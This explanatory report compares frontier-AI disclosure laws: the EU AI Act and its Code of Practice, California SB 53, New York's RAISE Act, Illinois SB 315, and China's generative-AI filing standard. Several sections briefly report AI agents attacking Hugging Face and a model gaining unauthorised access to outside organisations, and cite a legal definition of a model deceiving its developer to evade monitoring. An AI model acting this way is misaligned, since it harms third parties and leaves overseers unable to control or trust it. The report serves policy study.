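The EU's AI Office has more legal power over frontier models than the British and American evaluators do. Under the EU AI Act, developers must tell the AI Office about their most capable models, assess the risks and report serious incidents, but they don't need its approval to release a model. The AI Office can read far more about a model than the public can, although the main report may not arrive until launch day or later.

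### What the AI Act requires

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The developer's location makes no difference. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) notes that AI companies arrange their operations to exploit differences between countries' laws, but that the Act's broad scope limits this.

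These are the main articles in plain words:

- **Article 52:** A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.
- **Article 53:** A developer must write technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Companies that build on the model get information about its abilities and limits. The public gets a summary of the training content.
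- **Article 55:** A developer of a model with systemic risk must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".
- **Article 78:** Officials must keep what they learn confidential.
- **Article 91:** The Commission can demand documents and further information.
- **Article 92:** The AI Office can test a model itself if the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can ask for source code.
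- **Article 93:** The Commission can tell a developer to fix a problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Article 101:** The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official consolidated text, requires a developer to share its test results only "on request." The notification under the European Commission's *Article 52* only has to show that the model meets the threshold. If the AI Office relied on these two articles and made no requests, it would know little more than that a powerful model existed.

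### The Model Report

A voluntary code fills much of this gap. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* sets out how developers can meet their duties under Article 55. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

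A company that signs the chapter promises to send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report on each model with systemic risk. The report describes the model and its behaviour and explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable. It covers at least four dangers: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), hacking, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The developer must describe its tests and safeguards and include any reports by outside evaluators, or explain why it used none. It must also supply random samples of the model's responses during testing, which let officials check whether a good score reflects good behaviour or lenient marking.

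The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the EU market. The developer can't redact it unless a national security law requires it. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late. In that case, the developer must promptly send an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and any important changes in the risks. The detailed test results could reach the regulator three weeks after customers start using the model.

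Developers can submit the report on launch day, so it does not have to delay the release. The AI Office can therefore examine a model's risks before release only if the developer sends the report early or answers the office's questions beforehand. The report is more useful for supervision after release, because developers must update it when their case for accepting the risks no longer holds, and normally every six months for their most capable models.

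The public gets less information than regulators do. Developers must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they make the first judgement about whether it is necessary. They can leave out commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published. The Code sets no deadline for the summary and does not require one for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed.

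Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the leading French developer, Mistral, signed the Code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which requires Model Reports. Meta refused in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories that August. The Act still binds companies that don't sign, and they must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

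### One release as a calendar

Suppose a signatory trains a model called Curlew. On 1 March 2027 it learns that the training run will pass the threshold, and it plans to launch the model on 1 June. In September it learns that Curlew played a part in a serious cyberattack on a company.

| Date | What happens | AI Office | National authorities | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Last day to notify the Commission | Evidence that Curlew meets the threshold | Nothing automatically | Curlew's name, once the Commission adds it to its list |
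| 1 June | Launch | Full Model Report, or an interim one | Technical documentation on request | Summary of training content |
| 22 June | Last day for a late Model Report | Full report | Nothing automatically | A summary of the report if necessary, with no fixed date |
| 1 September | Developer learns of Curlew's part in the attack | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Nothing required |
| 6 September | Five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach | First incident report | The same report where appropriate | Nothing required |
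| 4 October | Four weeks after the first report | Update if the incident is unresolved | Update where appropriate | Nothing required |
| 1 December | Six months after launch | Updated Model Report, if Curlew is still among the developer's most capable models | Nothing automatically | Updated summary if necessary |

The deadline for reporting the incident depends on the harm. The developer would have two days if the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, and ten days if someone had died. It would have 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights. It would also have to submit a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The Code sets these deadlines. The Act does not specify a number of days for incidents involving general-purpose models.

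The AI Office has no right to a Model Report during the 78 days between notification and launch. National authorities are entitled to even less information. If an authority can't finish investigating a high-risk product because it lacks information about the model inside, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

The developer can tell the public about the September attack at any time, because Article 78 restricts the officials who receive information, not the company that supplies it.

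### Could someone request a Model Report?

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, national security and continuing investigations. They may ask only for data they strictly need.

A separate EU law, Regulation 1049/2001, lets EU residents request documents held by EU institutions, including documents from companies. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can take another 15. It must refuse if disclosure would harm public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A requester can ask the Commission to reconsider and then go to the European Ombudsman or the EU's General Court.

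Neither law automatically overrides the other, so a judge would have to reconcile them. The Commission would probably ask for a general presumption of confidentiality, which would let it refuse a whole category of documents without examining each one. The Court of Justice accepted such a presumption for state-aid files in 2010, in *Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau*. It reasoned partly that the companies affected had no right to see the file and should not be able to get it through a public access request.

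A ruling on medicines offers requesters some help. In *PTC Therapeutics* (2020), the Court let the EU's drug regulator release a clinical study report over the manufacturer's objection because the company had not shown concretely how disclosure would hurt it. A developer that opposed the release of its Model Report might likewise have to identify the harmful passages. But in that case the regulator wanted to publish, and the Court treated the presumption as optional for institutions, so the Commission can still use it.

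In *Breyer* (2023), which was not decided under the AI Act, the Court upheld a partial refusal to release documents about an EU-funded experiment with an automated lie detector for border checks. That system was still a research project, and the public has a stronger interest in the risks of a model that millions of people already use.

No request for a Model Report appears to have reached the EU courts yet. A requester might also first face a dispute over whether the Commission holds the report. The Code requires developers to give the AI Office "access" to it through a secure channel, and the Commission could argue that viewing a document on a developer's system does not amount to holding it.

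### The first information requests

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until a year later. It sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining that power. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August 2026, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents developers before the regulator.

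Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first went to developers of advanced models and covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that Chinese companies were among the recipients and that the Commission was reviewing the replies.

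Developers must answer the letters even though, according to Mätzler, they were titled "Simple request for information". A new article on AI systems lets companies decline to answer a "simple request". Article 91, which covers models, has no such exception, and under it the developer "shall supply the information requested".

The Commission did not name the companies at first. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed at a summit in Dublin that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report linking the requests to two incidents from the summer: the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had reportedly found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

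It is unclear whether these were new requests. Virkkunen said they covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. That closely matches Mondaq's description of the August letters, so she may have named two of the original recipients. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported an investigation, but a request for information normally comes before formal proceedings. The public has not seen the questions or the answers.

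Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The *EU AI Act* (2024) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during the test phase but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

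This interpretation stretches the text. The Act defines placing a model on the market as first supplying it for distribution or use in a commercial activity, and a model that escapes from a test has not been supplied to anyone. The European Commission has better arguments. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the rules can also apply to models used for internal processes that are essential to a company's products. And if a model was already on sale when it misbehaved in a test, the developer can't rely so easily on the exclusion for work before release.

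Whether the Act applies before launch will affect the review window. If it doesn't, a developer could argue that it doesn't have to answer the AI Office's questions until its model is on the market.

The AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Virkkunen has said that a scientific panel of 60 experts is helping the Commission advise companies on how to evaluate their models and how long the evaluations should take. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or ordered a test of a model.

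### What the Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 law that amended the Act, mostly delayed rules for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that sorts job applications or controls a safety function in a machine. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Providers of many stand-alone high-risk systems must enter them in an EU database that anyone can search, but systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section that only authorities can read. Companies will have to register little until the high-risk rules apply, so the delay also limits what the public can see. The Commission also proposed ending the duty to register systems that fall into a listed category but that their providers consider low-risk. Parliament and the member states kept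 that duty. Without it, outsiders would have had no simple way to find companies that had exempted themselves.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in its opening recitals that the delay followed from the late arrival of both the technical standards companies need and the national bodies that would check compliance, which made the burden "heavier than expected". More than 40 European executives, including the heads of Airbus and Mistral, had made a broader argument in July 2025, when they called for a two-year pause to protect the continent's competitiveness. The point about standards is convincing, since companies can't follow standards that don't exist, but it is a weaker reason to delay registration, which mainly requires a company to describe its system.

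The Omnibus did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, and it gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows a new duty to publish decisions about those systems, including the companies' names and any penalties. The articles on supervising general-purpose models contain no equivalent duty. If a chatbot of this kind broke the rules, the AI Office would have to publish its decision, but it might not have to if the fault lay in the underlying model.

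### Do the reports delay European releases?

Technology companies often say that EU rules make Europeans wait for new AI. When Google signed the Code in 2025, it warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development and deployment in Europe, and that some requirements might expose trade secrets.

Several products did arrive late, but other laws explain the best-known cases:

- Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and in the EU that July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised concerns.
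- Apple held back several AI features in 2024, citing an EU competition law, the Digital Markets Act.
- Meta withheld a model that could process images in 2024, mainly because of uncertainty about using Europeans' data for training.
- OpenAI released its Sora video generator in the EU in February 2025, about 11 weeks after its American launch. British users had to wait just as long, although the AI Act does not apply in Britain.

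All four cases came before the duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. Five days after that, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in Europe and the United States at the same time. This is limited evidence that the duties don't delay releases, because the company could not yet be fined. But the Code lets a developer launch first and finish the full Model Report within 15 business days, so writing the report should rarely delay a release.

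A developer that would otherwise have skipped an outside evaluation may need extra weeks to arrange one, and it may not tell anyone why it launched late. Virkkunen worries more about rushed launches. She said fierce competition could lead companies to sell products they had not tested enough, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

### Can outsiders check the summaries?

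The complaint that public summaries are too thin has better support, at least in the rules. The Code calls only for "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards. A reader of such a summary could learn that a developer had tested its model for hacking skills and judged the risk acceptable, but not how many attempts the testers made or what the model did in them. Only the AI Office receives the random samples that would help a reader judge the tests.

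Some companies publish far more than the Code requires, but even OpenAI's detailed system card for GPT-6 Astra did not prepare readers for what AISI later found. The developer still chooses which evidence to publish, and outsiders can't compare the published document with the full Model Report to see what is missing.

The public also depends on companies to publish what the law requires. More than 30 companies had not published detailed training summaries a year after that duty began. Some may still have had time, because models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Outsiders can easily notice a missing training summary, but they can't tell whether a developer sent the AI Office a Model Report or used the 15-day extension, because neither the Act nor the Code requires the office to announce when it receives a report.

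## What do California, New York and Illinois require AI companies to disclose?

Three US states have passed laws that require developers of frontier models to publish safety information. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike the EU's Code, the state laws require developers to publish a report on a new model by launch day, but none requires them to wait for an official to read it before launching.

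### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

The law covers catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. The law doesn't cover everyday harms, such as bad medical advice.

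A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", its own rules for managing these risks. The framework describes how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects an unreleased model from theft. The company must follow its framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could apparently loosen a rule, launch a model and explain the change a month later. Because a company can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to keep its promises vague.

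Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

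The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, but not for evaluation. A developer can therefore give a model to CAISI without publishing anything. Giving it to a group of banks for their own work appears to count as deployment, so the report would be due then, even if the public got the model months later.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The Attorney General could probably demand that version in a lawsuit, but no state agency receives it routinely.

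Some information goes only to the state. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Companies often use a new model themselves before selling it, so this summary could warn the state about a model before its release. The office has no power under SB 53 to delay the release.

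Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

These incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public-records law. Legislators said that releasing the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. But the exemption has no time limit, so it would still cover a report on a weakness the developer fixed years earlier.

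From 2027 the office must instead produce a yearly summary of incidents, without names, for the governor and the legislature. Few companies are large enough to build frontier models. If only two report incidents in a year, a summary that protects their identities may reveal very little about what happened.

The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, far below the EU's maximum, and only from large developers.

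### Why there is no waiting period

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required developers to assess a model's dangers before releasing it and prohibited a release that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill set no fixed period for the assessment, but a company with worrying test results would have had to keep working on the model or risk breaking the law by releasing it. Under SB 53, a company can lawfully release a model it considers dangerous if its framework permits this and it reports the risk honestly.

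Newsom objected that SB 1047 was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to a California Assembly (2025) committee analysis. He convened a group of experts, and SB 53 followed their report. The committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" because it relied on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable. The bill passed the Senate 29 to 8 and the Assembly 45 to 7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

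Supporters of this approach argue that legislators don't yet know which safety rules work. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Critics thought legislators had conceded too much. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators had weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry.

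SB 53 should rarely delay a launch, since the large developers were already publishing system cards. Its main effect on timing is that companies can no longer publish the card several weeks after launching a model.

### GPT-6 Astra as an example

OpenAI's launch-day system card for GPT-6 Astra included the company's own test results and early results from AISI, so readers could see that an outside evaluator had taken part.

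SB 53 did not require OpenAI to add AISI's later finding on unsanctioned attacks to the card, because the law requires a report when a company deploys a new or substantially modified model. It also sets no timetable for correcting a card after launch.

The duty to justify redactions also does little for readers of a document like this. SB 53 requires only summaries of the risk assessments, so a developer can leave out the number of attempts in a test, or the model's worst answers, without redacting anything or having to justify the omission. A reader who looked only for redactions would miss most of what a company had withheld.

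### Incidents that developers need not report

SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
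- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

These definitions leave large gaps. If a foreign government stole the weights of a leading model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft to California. It might not have to report a cyberattack by an unsupervised model that caused $900 million in damage either, because the damage would be below the $1 billion threshold.

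The first serious test of SB 53 was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The law did not cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The attack caused no known deaths or injuries. The law's fourth definition of a critical safety incident comes closest, but it requires the model to deceive its own developer and to materially increase catastrophic risk, and a company could dispute that either happened. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Pho that settling for SB 53, the narrower law, had been a mistake.

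In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to breach another organisation's security and access its confidential data. OpenAI had opposed California's 2024 bill.

Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, the legislators behind the three state laws, didn't want to wait for amendments. On 4 September, they asked leading developers to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outside verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes their warning that AI was likely to advance faster than "the current speed of government action".

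### Has SB 53 worked so far?

There is little public evidence on whether companies are obeying SB 53. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* reports that shortly after the law took effect, the Office of Emergency Services had given developers contact details but had not released its official reporting system. The office's first summary of incidents is not due until January 2027. As of early December 2026, the Attorney General does not appear to have sued a developer under the law. That could mean companies are complying, or that officials can't easily detect violations.

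*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, is a detailed guide to putting SB 53 into practice. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for legislators, who may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and government bodies check their claims.

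The Carnegie report says California still needs to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. It recommends that the state build up its capacity to evaluate AI, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make progress much faster and harder to control.

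Under SB 53's definitions, the state had no right to a report on the Hugging Face attack, which supports the recommendation on incidents. But the report's claim that SB 53's approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims" is too generous. The law lets the Office of Emergency Services review what companies send it and lets the Attorney General sue, but it does not let officials inspect a company, test a model or routinely read an unredacted report. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers or violations to the Attorney General, and they may be the state's best source of information that companies have not chosen to share.

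One writer now works for the Office of Emergency Services, another for Anthropic, and an adviser for OpenAI, all organisations with a stake in the outcome. This doesn't discredit the recommendations, several of which would increase scrutiny of developers.

### New York replaced its deployment ban with a filing

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original bill would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required developers to have a written safety protocol before deployment, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*. The bill would have let the state's Attorney General read the unredacted protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety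 Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. The amendment she signed on 27 March 2026, printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original article and replaced it with one close to SB 53. This went much further than the "certain clarifications" she had described in her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

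The amended act still contains a ban on deployment, but it applies only when a large developer has not filed a disclosure statement or has not paid its share of the cost of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Such a developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement must give the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts. The office can ask for more, but the act does not require test results. A developer that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, so filing 30 days late could cost it $30,000 plus the unpaid share.

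The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, so the public can at least see which ones have met this duty.

New York's act is stricter than California's in several respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. They must describe "in detail" how they handle catastrophic risk, while SB 53 requires them to describe only how they "approach" it. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each. The office can also write rules requiring more reporting or publication, for example after an incident, so New York could expand disclosure without passing another law. But the act copies California's definition of a critical safety incident, including its gaps.

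### Illinois requires yearly audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in early July 2026. The act made Illinois the first state to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, which gives companies time to prepare for the three states' requirements together.

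The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the Senate, sets out how an audit would work. Each year, a large developer would choose an auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer couldn't make payment depend on the result. The auditor could read everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer could require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and could restrict note-taking.

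The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material failures and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. In the White House Accord, by contrast, the companies promised only to give a board committee the results of outside assessments.

The Senate's version gives the auditor better access than it gives the state. Officials receive the redacted report, and if they ask for the auditor's report, they get that with redactions too. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes. But the audit provisions give officials no clear right to one.

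These audits would not delay a launch, because they happen once a year rather than before each release. If a developer released a model in February 2028 and its auditor finished in December, the public could read the findings in January 2029, when the company may already have replaced the model. The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework and the law, not whether the model is dangerous, so a company with weak rules could pass by following them.

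The table compares the three laws. The details for Illinois come from the Senate's version, except for the starting dates.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Waiting period before launch | None | None | None |
| Safety information due at launch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
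| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the incident report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and Attorney General |
| Can the public request the incident report? | No | No | No |
| First yearly state summary due | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

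### California's plans for verifiers and shutdowns

California passed two laws in 2026 to build up a supply of outside experts. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess whether an AI system is safe. AB 1405 creates a state registry for auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence. On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to implement both laws sooner and asked a group of experts for further proposals within two months, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Ideas included placing verifiers inside developers' offices and widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

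The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes proposals released on 18 November. The state would set minimum safety standards itself, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, and could also cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors.

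These are recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them. If they require an outside verifier to finish testing before a model can go on sale, they would create a compulsory review window, which SB 53 deliberately avoided. The length of that window would matter a great deal, but the governor's announcement does not specify one.

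### Should federal law override the states?

Many technology companies and Republican politicians want federal preemption, a national law that would override state AI laws. They argue that a developer might otherwise have to satisfy fifty different sets of rules before releasing a model nationwide, and that legal work, separate filings and conflicting definitions would delay the release. The strictest state could also end up setting policy for the whole country, because a company is unlikely to build a different model for each state.

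The three frontier laws give this argument only limited support. One system card could satisfy the launch requirements in all three states. Incident-reporting deadlines differ, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) objects to "another unique state standard", but a developer can meet all the deadlines by reporting everywhere within 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the states have in effect created a national standard. The extra filings cost money but need not delay a release.

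California and New York can also let a developer follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of their own if the federal rules are at least as strict. The Senate's version of the Illinois bill would allow this only if federal law also required comparable audits. Within California, SB 53 prevents conflicting local rules by overriding city and county laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

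The states' main argument against preemption is that Congress has nothing to replace their laws with. Random Lengths News noted in September that no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents. Preemption without a federal replacement would therefore remove the public's right to a safety report at launch while saving the companies little time.

Congress has not preempted state AI laws so far. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill. The ban's sponsors preferred a single national framework to differing state laws, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal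 a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges that the law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law.

The White House published a plan for Congress in March 2026. It would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to *Trump’s AI Policy Framework Leaves Most Vulnerable Exposed* (Saubestre, 2026), an article critical of the plan. States could keep their zoning powers, rules for their own use of AI, and general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. SB 53 and its counterparts don't fit neatly into these categories, so they would probably be at risk. House Speaker Mike Johnson said he planned to make the plan law, but Congress does not appear to have passed it as of early December.

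California's November proposals could strengthen the case for preemption. A company can publish the same report in three states on the same day, but if each state required its own test before release, a nationwide launch would have to wait until the last test was finished.

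## What does China publish when it approves AI services?

China publishes the names of the AI services it has cleared and the pass marks in its test standard, but not how any service scored. China runs the only large system that requires many chatbots and similar services to get government clearance before they open to the public. By 31 October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, had cleared 1,245 services.

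### How a service gets clearance

Seven government departments issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, and the rules took effect on 15 August. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

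Providers need clearance for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", meaning services that could influence what people think or move them to act together. The phrase is broad enough to cover most public chatbots. Under Article 17, providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Han Kun.

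One kind of filing is close to simply notifying the government. According to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a Guangzhou city government guide, a company files its algorithm within ten working days after the service starts. The company submits its own assessment of the algorithm's safety and a draft of the information to be made public.

Providers submit a generative AI service for filing, often called a model filing, before launch. The provincial regulator passes the application to the CAC, which lists the service with a number if the application succeeds. In practice, the model filing is a licence. Sostav's *Apple получила разрешение на запуск Apple Intelligence на iPhone в Китае*, citing Reuters, says that generative AI services can reach the mass market only after the regulator approves them.

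A service built on a model that the CAC has cleared needs only a lighter registration with the local regulator. A travel company that built a public chatbot on Alibaba's Qwen, for example, could register the chatbot locally because Alibaba had already filed the model.

### What the test requires

The current national standard for these services is GB/T 45654-2025, issued on 25 April 2025 and in force since 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but one of its stated purposes is to support filing and registration, so applicants have good reason to follow it. CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security among the organisations that drafted the standard.

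The main steps are:

1. **Check the training data.** The company samples each source and rejects it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then checks at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. An automated check of at least 10% of the data has a pass mark of 98%.
2. **Write the questions.** The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks and every language the service supports. It updates the bank at least once a month.
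3. **Test the answers.** People judge the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random. Software also checks the answers to at least 1,000. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
4. **Test the refusals.** The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. It tries at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

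After an important update, the company must assess the model again in-house.

The standard sets a minimum number of questions for each risk in the main bank.

| Group of risks | Risks | Questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 | 100 |
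| Violating other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

The company can distribute the remaining 870 questions as it likes. Because the pass mark applies to the whole bank, a model can do very badly on one risk and still pass. Suppose a bank of 2,000 includes only the minimum 20 questions on privacy. A model that violated someone's privacy in all 20 answers would lose about one percentage point, and it can lose ten and still pass.

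None of the 31 risks concerns a model's ability to hack, help build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. Questions on terrorism or national security might touch on the first two, but the test measures whether answers are acceptable, not how capable the model is. Readers who want to know how well a Chinese model can hack have to rely on foreign evaluations, such as the one of Kimi K3 that AISI and CAISI published in July 2026.

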